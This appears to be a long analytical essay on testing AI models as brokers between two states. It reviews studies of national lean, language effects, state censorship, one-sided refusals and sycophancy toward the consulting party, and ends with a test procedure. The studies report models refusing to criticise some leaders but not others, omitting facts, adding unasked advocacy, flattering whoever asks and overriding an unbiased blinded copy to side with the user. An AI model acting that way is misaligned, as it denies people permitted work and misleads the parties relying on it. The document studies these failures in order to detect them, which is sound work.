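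This shows that the models treated countries differently, but not which ones they favoured. Advice to attack might reflect confidence in the United States, but following it might also get Americans killed. Swapping the countries also doesn't always produce equivalent cases. In one scenario, a powerful state considers intervening against a weaker one's reforms, and the pairs include the United States and Cuba, and Russia and Georgia. A model may give different advice for each pair because the relationships differ. Jensen and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the analysis using only scenarios common to all five countries. This reduces the problem, but the opponents could still vary.

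The models in these three studies are now obsolete. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, and Jensen and colleagues ran their closed models in December 2024. The newer version of the benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), adds only DeepSeek V3, which newer models have also overtaken. The study designs are still useful, but the scores are not a sound basis for choosing a broker in 2026.

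### Which leaders a model will help to criticise

A broker might also favour a state by declining to do something. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measured this in requests for political criticism. In March 2026 the Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

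On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones, but the rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% about the permissive ones, GPT-5.2 refused 24% and 23%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. When asked for flyers against political leaders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests about Xi Jinping and none of the five about Donald Trump.

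These refusals protect authoritarian leaders from criticism, but when the same study asked whether the user should support a government, the models that answered were more likely to say yes for the permissive places. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest in the restrictive places. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. A model might therefore discourage a protest against a government it had also declined to endorse, perhaps because of the risk to the protester. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably show what caused its answer.

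Taiwan complicates any explanation based on local law. It has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The study can't show why, and it covers only ten places and two kinds of critical material. Several of the companies have also released newer models since March.

Testers comparing how a broker treats states A and B should count refusals as results. Suppose the broker drafts A's complaint about B's data halls but refuses to draft B's complaint about A, saying it is too sensitive. If the testers score only completed answers, they will discard the clearest evidence of bias.

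### Recent tests with controls

*Poli-Bias* (August 2026) gives models legally equivalent conflicts and varies the countries involved. It scores the answers for differences in framing, severity, argument, moral or legal reasoning, and attribution of responsibility. Its controls are fictional countries and real pairs of countries with no notable recent conflict. Every model treated countries in tension or active conflict more unevenly than the controls. For some models, much of this unevenness came from answering normally about one country but declining to answer, or disputing the premise, when the other took its place.

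*PowerBench* (October 2026) tests 24 models on requests that would shift power from a target to the user. When the user and target were on opposite sides of the rivalry between the United States and China, the models' answers depended on which side the user was on. When the researchers swapped two neutral countries instead, the difference was −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. American and Chinese models leaned the same way. The study found no net bias for or against China overall, although models resisted requests in which China would take power from its allies or from neutral countries.

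The controls help to rule out the possibility that models give erratic answers whenever a name changes. They also show that a model can treat neutral or fictional countries evenly and still favour one of two real rivals, so a model being tested as a broker might pass a trial that uses "State A" and "State B" but fail with the actual names.

### When the instrument decides the answer

A government that already distrusts a broker can find a study to support its view. An American official could cite the UN votes and a Russian or Chinese official the endorsement experiment, and both would be quoting real results about the same models. DeepSeek's models show how much the result depends on the test. They rated Chinese sponsorship about the same as American, rated it lower when they had to give reasons, and voted least like China by S-score. But in the Oversight Board's opinion questions, DeepSeek-V3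 gave answers favourable to China's leaders and institutions 60 times out of 60.

Averaging such results into one national score would make little sense, because there may be no single attitude to China behind them. It is safer to treat lean as a property of a model performing a particular task. A and B should give most weight to tests that resemble the broker's actual work, with their own names, invented facts and full written reasons. For the arbiter, this means many disputes like the one over B's two halls, each paired with its mirror image. The mediator also needs a test that changes a proposal's diplomatic style but not its substance. Published studies are still useful for showing what to look for, such as one-sided refusals.

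The two governments should choose these tests before anyone runs them. If they wait for the results, A will defend the test that makes the broker look fair and B the one that makes it look biased, and each will find published studies to cite in support.

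## Why models lean toward a country, and how language changes it

How the two governments should deal with a model's lean toward A depends on what causes it. If the lean comes from the text the model learned from, the developer can change the mix of texts. If it comes from post-training, the developer can retrain the model. If it appears only in one language, the treaty can specify which languages the broker works in. If it comes from a filter in the company's online service, A and B can run the model on their own machines.

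To find the source of a model's lean, researchers change one stage of its development and hold the others fixed. The endorsement and UN voting studies couldn't do this because they tested only finished commercial models.

### Before and after post-training

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven pairs of downloadable models, each made up of a model that had only been pre-trained and the same company's post-trained version. Three pairs came from Western companies (France's Mistral, Meta's LLaMA and Google's Gemma) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen, Baichuan, 01.AI's Yi and Zhipu's GLM).

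The test used 79 short scenarios in English, French and Chinese, covering 13 kinds of dispute between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down and kills the crew. One side blames a navigation error and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers filled in the country names from 28 pairs, and balanced the roles so that the first country named was the aggressor in some versions and the defender in others.

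They then asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose it for the first question and avoid it for the second. If it chooses China both times, it is probably reacting to the name or its position rather than judging the conduct.

The score is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by another:

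score for China = ln [*P*(China) / *P*(other country)]

A score of zero means the model gives both answers the same probability. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Each question was asked with the countries in both orders, because position in the list often affects a model's answer. If China scores 1.5 when listed first and 0.5 when listed second, the average of 1.0 is the lean, and the 0.5 difference from that average in each order is the effect of position.

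In six of the seven families, post-training moved the score in the direction Bladon and Bent associate with the family's maker. All three Western families moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. The Chinese families varied much more. The last column of the table below adds the reported effect of Chinese prompts to the English score.

| Family | Raw model, English | Post-trained, English | Post-trained, Chinese |
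|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +1.92 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.30 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | +0.16 |

Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It favoured China most against Japan and the United States, and much less against Indonesia and Venezuela. No other Chinese model ended up clearly favouring China in English, and Yi shifted away from China.

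### How much the comparison proves

Qwen is strong evidence that post-training can create a lean, but the evidence for a general pattern across model families is weaker. If each family were equally likely to move either way, seven families would split at least six to one, in either direction, about one time in eight (*p* = 0.125). A second test, which also counts the size of each shift, gives *p* = 0.032, but Qwen's very large shift contributes a lot to that result.

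"The maker's direction" is also a loose description, because for the Western families it means only "against China". Mistral, the French model, scored −1.46 on favouring France when asked in English, and all three Western models disfavoured China least when its opponent was the United States. One wouldn't expect these results if each company had taught its model to prefer its own country.

Post-training might also have made some models more decisive without changing which side they preferred. All the raw models except GLM's scored slightly below zero, between −0.73 and −0.15. In the Western families, whose scores became strongly negative, post-training may have amplified this existing lean. Amplification can't explain Qwen, which went from near neutral to strongly positive. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't separate the two explanations in general, or tell whether a company intended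 the shift or caused it by accident while training for something else, such as helpfulness.

Some of the measurements are not very reliable. The raw Mistral model's score is based on two permitted answers that together received only 0.04% of its probability. The raw GLM model behaved unlike the other six, perhaps because its developer had already trained it on some instruction data. The main results also use only the 31 scenarios in which models usually reversed their answers between the two questions, though the effects had the same direction when a looser filter kept 75 scenarios. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and far less capable than the systems a government would consider in late 2026.

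In the check that matters most for an arbiter, the post-trained models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. Six of the seven scores kept their sign, but their sizes changed considerably. GLM's score went from −0.10 to −2.47, a strong lean against its maker's country. Qwen's score fell to +0.84, and its choices split almost evenly because it tended to pick whichever country was named second. Counting only those choices would have shown almost no national lean, even though the order of the names decided many of them.

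Bladon and Bent also tested invented countries. Qwen rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest, while Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. A test designer who replaces real names with invented ones should therefore check what the new names sound like. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its lean by about half.

### The language of the case

Mistral favoured France only when asked in French. Its score rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, and no other post-trained model's score changed sign so clearly. But Mistral assigned only 9% of its probability to the permitted answers in English, compared with 60% in French, so some of the change may come from the model answering properly in French but not in English.

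Chinese prompts had no consistent effect. They moved five of the seven post-trained models toward China and two away from it, which is well within chance. To see whether post-training made models more sensitive to language, Bladon and Bent subtracted the shift in each raw model from the shift in its post-trained partner:

[*s*(post, Chinese) − *s*(post, English)] − [*s*(raw, Chinese) − *s*(raw, English)]

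The difference is 2.64 − 0.60 = 2.04 for Mistral and −0.99 − 0.13 = −1.12 for Qwen. The average over all seven models is 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero.

By contrast, all seven raw models moved toward China in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. They would all move in the same direction by chance about one time in 64. The shift is what one would expect if Chinese text were more favorable to China. However, the Chinese scenarios imitated the style of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and another language model translated them, so the translation itself may have favored China.

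The language of the documents matters as well as the language of the question. In a separate check, Mistral scored −3.02 on China when everything was in English. Translating only the question into Chinese raised this to −1.09, and translating only the scenario raised it to −0.03. So if A and B each file evidence in their own language, the broker could lean one way while reading A's file and the other way while reading B's, even if both governments ask their questions in English.

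Tests on other subjects have given mixed results on how much language matters. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that five Chinese models handled false pro-China claims almost identically in English and Mandarin. CEPA, a policy institute, describes an audit in which DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points. A and B therefore can't assume that a result in one language will or won't hold in another.

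### What the training text contributes

There is good evidence that the data matter too, despite Bladon and Bent's title. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of web text for passages that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

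To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers gave each version of Llama 2, a model originally trained on little Chinese, extra pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The sets were government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web text. Every version then went through standard English post-training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers about China than the original did almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. The other two sets of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When the question was whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, while the answer from the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles was that China was a democratic country. Because the versions differed in their training text, this is direct evidence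 that data can create a lean, at least in a small and now very old model.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the evidence about their models is less direct. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about China without knowing the language of each prompt. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75% of the time, against about 50% for questions that weren't about China. The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of some language. The less free a country's press was, the more prompting in its own language rather than English tilted answers in its government's favour. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways.

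The original audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates. Waight and colleagues are an academic team, but they disclose that some of them own shares in AI companies and that one agreed to join Google DeepMind after the journal accepted the paper.

The two explanations are compatible. A model may get its associations with a country from its training text, and post-training may then strengthen, hide or reverse them. The tests also involve different tasks, since blaming China for an invented airspace clash differs from describing its parliament.

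People choose the data a model is trained on. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language text with special care to remove state propaganda, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views. That seems a reasonable response to a real distortion. But if Russia were one of the broker's principals, it would call the filter biased, and its rival would say the same about leaving the text in.

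Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, studied finished models on a much larger scale. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported. In a fresh conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was. Both the language and the maker's region affected the ratings. American models working in English gave more positive ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese mostly gave more positive ratings to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

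The study does not fully support its title, because a company's home region affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its post-training, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to separate these effects. The small Qwen 2.5 was by far the most pro-China model that Bladon and Bent tested. But among the Chinese models that Buyl and colleagues tested, a larger Qwen 2.5 looked relatively international in outlook, and Baidu's model leaned more toward China and Russia.

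### What governments require

Some of the pressure on developers comes from law. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids several kinds of content, including content "harming the nation's image". Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before release. Article 21 punishes violations under existing laws. Companies must also ensure their training data are lawful and prevent illegal content by screening and retraining, so the rules apply to both stages of training.

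Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8% of the time. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so a shortage of candid Chinese text can't fully explain that gap. The gap also narrowed on less sensitive topics, which suggests that it does not simply reflect weaker technology.

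ChatGLM had the fewest refusals of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing censorship, but ChatGLM also came from a university, which might explain the difference, and one model is too little evidence to decide. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish cause. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

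American policy works through government purchasing. In his July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to keep out. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts. Private users can still buy any model they like, so this is a much lighter constraint than requiring a licence to release a model.

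The order is mainly about domestic American arguments and may have little effect on how a model views other countries. But it gives one government a say in what counts as neutral, and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to comply. Buyl and colleagues warn that rules enforcing neutrality are open to political abuse because neutrality is so poorly defined. If a company from A supplies the broker, B will want to know which of A's rules the company had to follow.

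### Tests run by an interested party

The best-known official tests of national narratives come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that in these tests DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the result.

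CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These figures can't be compared with its September figures for DeepSeek, because CAISI had expanded its set of questions in between. Its reports on two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, give no narrative scores.

CAISI has an obvious interest in the outcome. In his AI Action Plan, the president told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and academic studies point the same way. The bigger problem is that CAISI looked only for Chinese official narratives, so a model that repeated every misleading claim from Washington could have got a perfect score. A fair version for A and B would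 include official claims from both governments, and each would have to accept that some of its own belonged on the list.

Private testers have interests too. Aleph Alpha, a German company that develops its own AI, tested Chinese models on 967 sensitive topics and found balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, as Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports. Ozerov (2026), a researcher at Vals AI, which sells evaluations, reached a more mixed conclusion in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, finding that some Chinese models criticise Beijing freely and that GLM-5.3 Flash gave a direct "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. But Ozerov counts any agreement with an official position as a pro-China lean. Governments are sometimes right, so this scoring could penalise a broker for accurate answers.

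### Refusal, omission and advocacy

A single score for "alignment with the government's line" mixes refusal, omission and advocacy, which would harm a negotiation in different ways. Suppose state A asks the broker about state B's two data halls. The broker could refuse to discuss them, describe their separate power lines but omit their shared owner, or advocate for B by adding, unasked, that B has always honoured its treaties.

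Omissions are harder to detect than refusals, which testers can easily count and A would notice at once. Pan and Xu found omissions in answers that looked complete. When asked about internet censorship in China, one model's answer stated that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but left out the system that blocks foreign websites. A reader who didn't already know about that system would have no reason to suspect a gap. To catch such omissions, testers need a list of the facts that a full answer should contain, written before they see any answers.

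A model can advocate for a country when asked about something else. CEPA reports that when Estonian testers asked DeepSeek about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, it added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* distinguishes this shaping of opinion from simple censorship, and found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it. The agency's job is to counter foreign influence, so it has a reason to look hard for such cases.

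Some answers are false. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. This could be deliberate concealment or a guess by a model trained on too little text about Liu. Asking the same question in English would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then answers correctly, it has learned the fact, and something about the Chinese prompt is suppressing it.

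Mirrored cases would miss much of this, because an event such as Tiananmen has no American counterpart to swap in. Bladon and Bent's symmetrical scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang, where the two researchers expect Chinese companies' preferences to be strongest. An arbiter that rules only on data halls may never deal with such subjects, but a mediator in wider talks probably would. For a mediator, each government should therefore also list the subjects on which it suspects the other's models of staying silent.

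## Testing for deference to whichever party is asking

A model with a national lean favours the same state whoever is asking. A model without one can still defer heavily to the asker, favouring whichever state it is talking to.

Suppose A and B each consult the arbiter in private before the hearing on B's two halls, and the arbiter tells each side's lawyers that their reading of the treaty is the stronger one. A test that averaged over both sessions would find no bias, because the two favours cancel out. But both governments now have a less accurate view of their chances. Say the ruling is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, arguing the case costs each side 10, and each side really has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a ruling, so both would gain from any settlement that gives each of them more than 40. If each leaves its session believing that it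 has a 70% chance, each will want at least 70 − 10 = 60, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Such overconfidence is plausible, since Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, cite research in which sycophantic models made people more extreme and more overconfident.

The favours also stop cancelling out once the states use the broker unequally. If each private session moves the mediator's draft threshold for large sites 10 megawatts towards the asker's position, and A holds nine sessions to B's four, the draft moves 50 megawatts A's way. If only the latest conversation matters, the advantage goes to whichever state speaks to the mediator last. Swapping the states' names would not reveal either habit, because the mediator would favour either state in the same way under the same conditions.

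### One dispute, two possible askers

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) contains the cleanest test. It uses 60 everyday disputes over things like overhanging trees, loans, inheritance and child custody. Each dispute has one set of facts and two accounts of them, one from each party's point of view. Every prompt contains both accounts in full. The prompts for a given dispute differ only in which account the user calls "my side" and which account comes first. This gives four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts in total.

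The model must say in one word whether it sides with the user or with the other party. The measure uses log-odds, like Bladon and Bent's scores for China:

*D* = ln [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] when A is asking − ln [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] when B is asking

Here *P*(A) is the probability that the model sides with A, and the score averages over the two orders. If *D* is zero, it makes no difference who asks.

The average was 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, and 9.34 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When the two sides of a dispute are otherwise equally strong, 9.34 means odds of about 107 to 1 in favour of whoever is asking, and 16.10 means about 3,000 to 1. Qwen favoured the asker in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the asker on average but favoured the other side in a minority of disputes. Christian and Mazor warn against relying on averages because a bias towards one user does not make up for a bias against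 another user in a different dispute.

Both models are old, and a forced one-word answer leaves no room for "it depends", so the effect sizes are weak evidence about a broker built in late 2026. The design is still good and would work for states with almost no changes.

Christian and Mazor tried to stop this deference with three instructions: not to be sycophantic, to ignore the fact that one party was the user, and to answer as if the model didn't know which party that was. Qwen's average bias towards the user stayed above 11 under all three. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most of them, but the instruction not to be sycophantic took it to −5.94, which means odds of about 20 to 1 against the user in an evenly matched dispute. A treaty clause ordering the broker not to favour the state consulting it could therefore leave that state worse off.

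A companion experiment on race and gender suggests why such instructions work poorly. The models made 65 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, both with and without the person's race and gender in the text. Including these details shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, counting shifts in either direction. Asking the model what it would have decided without the details somewhat reduced the average bias between groups, but the gap from the answers it actually gave without them grew to 9.24. The model was evidently poor at predicting how it would answer without the details, much as people are.

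### A copy that doesn't know who is asking

Unlike a person, a language model can consult a copy of itself that never received a particular piece of information. Christian and Mazor's remedy replaces "my side" and "their side" with randomly lettered labels, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". A copy of the model with no access to the original conversation reads this version and picks a side. The first model, whose context identifies which person is the user, then receives the copy's answer and gives its own.

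This reduced deference far more than any instruction alone, but statistically significant deference remained under all three instructions. Both models usually followed their blinded copies, and did so more often when the copy had sided with the user. GPT-4.1 followed 83% of the answers that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't, while Qwen followed 94% and 89%. The paper also gives an overall rate of 85% for Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

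Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they gave the answer that favored the user even after seeing an unbiased one. "Knowingly" may be too strong, because the same pattern could come from a habit that the copy's answer only partly outweighed. The motive matters less to A and B than how often the broker overrides its copy and whom that helps. An inspector can work out both from the log, which records the blinded answer and the final answer for each override.

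An arbiter could adopt the blinded copy's answer as its ruling, which would remove the step where the deference comes back. A mediator can't do this as easily, because it has to know whose needs it is discussing.

Someone also has to do the blinding properly. Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted disputes themselves because the models were bad at it. In the dispute cases, Qwen almost never consulted a copy, and when the models did consult one, they often left out information the copy needed. In the race and gender cases, when Qwen was told to disregard gender, it still left gendered pronouns in at least 65% of the prompts it wrote for its copy. States are harder to disguise than roommates, because a filing that mentions 6 gigawatts of existing capacity identifies A however the filing is labelled.

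### Clearing both parties of blame

Another measure uses two verdicts from the model and doesn't require probabilities. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Yang and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the forum had judged the poster not at fault and paired each with a retelling from the other party's point of view. A model that answers "not at fault" to both versions has told both parties to the same conflict that they did nothing wrong.

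They ran this test on three small open models whose developers have published a version from each stage of training. The table shows how often each version cleared both parties. It splits post-training into supervised fine-tuning (on examples of good answers) and preference training (on comparisons between answers).

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
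|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

In these figures, sycophancy was already strong after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then raised it slightly in two models and lowered it in the third. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation, which is that preference training causes sycophancy because people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them. Yang and colleagues found much the same on three broader benchmarks, where preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. If this holds for larger models, replacing only the people who rate the answers would leave most of the sycophancy in place.

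This conclusion may not hold. The models have 3 to 8 billion weights, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so raters could have influenced them indirectly through that data. The contribution of pre-training is also unclear, because each raw model gave nearly every post the same label, which produced rates of 0.1% for one and 98.6% for another.

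The measure can't distinguish deference from leniency. The final Tülu 3 also cleared 99.4% of the posters whom the forum had found at fault. A model that acquits everyone would be useless as an arbiter too, but it would score close to 100% on the paired test without favouring the asker. To separate deference from leniency, testers need to know how the model judges the same conduct when the person asking had no part in it.

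### Strangers, feelings and long arguments

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, made that comparison by giving seven models 200 posts from the same forum, first as a story about an unnamed narrator and then as the user's own message. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgement from the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 4.0% for Llama and none for Claude.

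Part of this gap may come from a difference in the prompts rather than from flattery. The prompts about the narrator asked the model to comment on the narrator's conduct, while the user's message was just the post, with no request for an evaluation. A model might offer less criticism simply because nobody asked for it. A test for A and B should ask the same question in both conditions.

The study's second result avoids this problem because it compares users with other users. Li and colleagues added a note to the model's standing instructions about how the user had been feeling. Notes describing loneliness raised the rate of withheld criticism by 12.9 points on average, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. In a parallel test on unpopular opinions, the models often avoided the issue instead of agreeing. When the note described the user as angry, GPT-4o's rate of replacing disagreement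 with no position rose by 63 points, though this figure comes from only 38 posts. Governments also arrive at talks frightened, humiliated or angry, and some perform these feelings on purpose. A broker that doesn't mention the weak points in an angry government's case rewards this tactic.

The length of the conversation also matters. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user discuss 38 contested claims with each of 13 models over five turns, in Brazilian Portuguese. The user supported the claim in some conversations, opposed it in others and was undecided in the rest. A model mirrored the user on a topic if it ended up endorsing the claim with the supporter and rejecting it with the opponent. The median model did this on 50% of topics when users stated their view and asked for the model's opinion, and on 79%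 when they argued their side without ever asking for an opinion. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 21% to 87%.

Negotiators spend most of a private session arguing, so a test made of single questions would probably make a broker look steadier than it is. But models don't always mirror the user. Under argument, Kimi K2 did so on 23.7% of topics and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 7.9%. However, Nogueira and colleagues report that Haiku took the side opposite to the user's on about a fifth of topics, which is as much a response to the asker as agreement would be.

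### Adopting a client's story

A broker can also defer without giving a verdict, by building its analysis on one party's version of events. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in legal consultations based on 461 Chinese and American court cases. For each case, legal experts wrote one version of the facts as the client believed them and another as the court found them. A simulated client knew only the first version. The model, acting as the client's lawyer, had up to ten turns to ask questions and then wrote a legal memo, which a panel of AI judges compared with both versions.

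GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Two of its component scores are more useful for a broker: it gathered 84% of the relevant facts but scored only 0.583 for handling them correctly, for example by correcting a client's belief when the court had rejected it. Zhang and colleagues treat a wide gap like this as a sign that a model has accepted the client's story without testing it.

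In one case about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, yet scored 0.1 for handling the facts and zero for resolving the legal issues. It had accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. Every sentence in such a memo can be faithful to what the client said. If A's account of the two halls entered a joint draft this way, B would find no false statement to object to, even though the draft's framing had already settled the dispute in A's favour.

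The client's manner also mattered. Models did worst with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk, while clients who challenged the lawyer fared almost as well as cooperative ones. A government with a confident legal team might get better service from the same broker than one with inexperienced or guarded officials.

DLawBench is weaker evidence of deference than the paired tests, because a model can also mishandle facts through plain legal error. The benchmark never has the same model advise both parties, but it could naturally be extended to do so. If each memo on a case then favoured the client it was written for, poor legal skill alone could hardly explain it.

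### AI mediators with human disputants

Two experiments in 2026 tested AI mediators with human participants. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) studied private preparation before a negotiation, where deference is likely to do the most harm. Thirty-eight students each played one of three roommates in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes with an AI mediator built on GPT-4o, and 18 with a professional human mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups.

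The AI mediator differed from the human mediators in how much it agreed with people. It affirmed the participant in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Participants also rated the importance of each issue on a five-point scale before and after their session. The ratings rose by an average of 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with a human. The human mediators seem to have made people less attached to their demands, while the AI, if anything, made them more attached.

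Bergen and Kraus then wrote a version of the system that they call "neutral". Its instructions were to limit affirmation, push back on vague answers, ask how the roommates might see things and test whether hopes were realistic. A separate AI critic, which screened each message before the participant saw it, also became stricter, rejecting 22.2% of messages, up from 2.6%. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate.

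So the "neutral" instructions, with help from the critic, did reduce affirmation. The second study doesn't establish whether people also became more flexible, which was the point of reducing it. Trust in the mediator rose less than before, and the rise was no longer statistically significant, so candour may limit how much trust the mediator gains. The samples are small, no negotiation followed, and the AI prepared only one side of each dispute, so Bergen and Kraus can't show whether it would have challenged the other roommates equally hard.

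Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, did run the dispute itself, in 164 online disputes over a basketball jersey. A person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer, and they argued over a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies. An AI based on GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, with instructions to be "neutral" and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. A human novice mediated another 50, and 59 had no mediator.

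Talks failed in 47.3% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58.0% of those with a human mediator and 54.2% of those with none, differences small enough to be due to chance. But negative emotion in the seller's messages fell after the AI intervened, which did not happen after human interventions. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

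The experiment didn't measure whether the AI mediator was neutral. In disputes with more room for mutual gain, the AI's advantage over human mediators was statistically significant for the seller's score but not for the buyer's. This doesn't show that the AI favoured the human seller, because the two estimates were close (0.39 and 0.27), and the fact that only one was significant doesn't mean that they differ. The seller was also always a person and the buyer always a machine, so even a real difference would have several possible explanations. Hale and Gratch would have needed to swap the roles to tell them apart.

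### A procedure for private sessions

A and B could combine the best features of these studies in one test.

1. **Write the cases.** Each is an invented dispute, like the one over the two halls, with a fact sheet that both governments accept, an account from each side and a checklist for catching omissions.

2. **Run eight versions of each case.** Exchange which state holds which position, which state's delegation is in the session, and which account comes first. The first exchange measures national lean, and the second measures deference. Then add a session in which a neutral third party asks the same question about "Party D" and "Party Q". This shows how the broker judges the case when neither side is listening, and separates deference from leniency.

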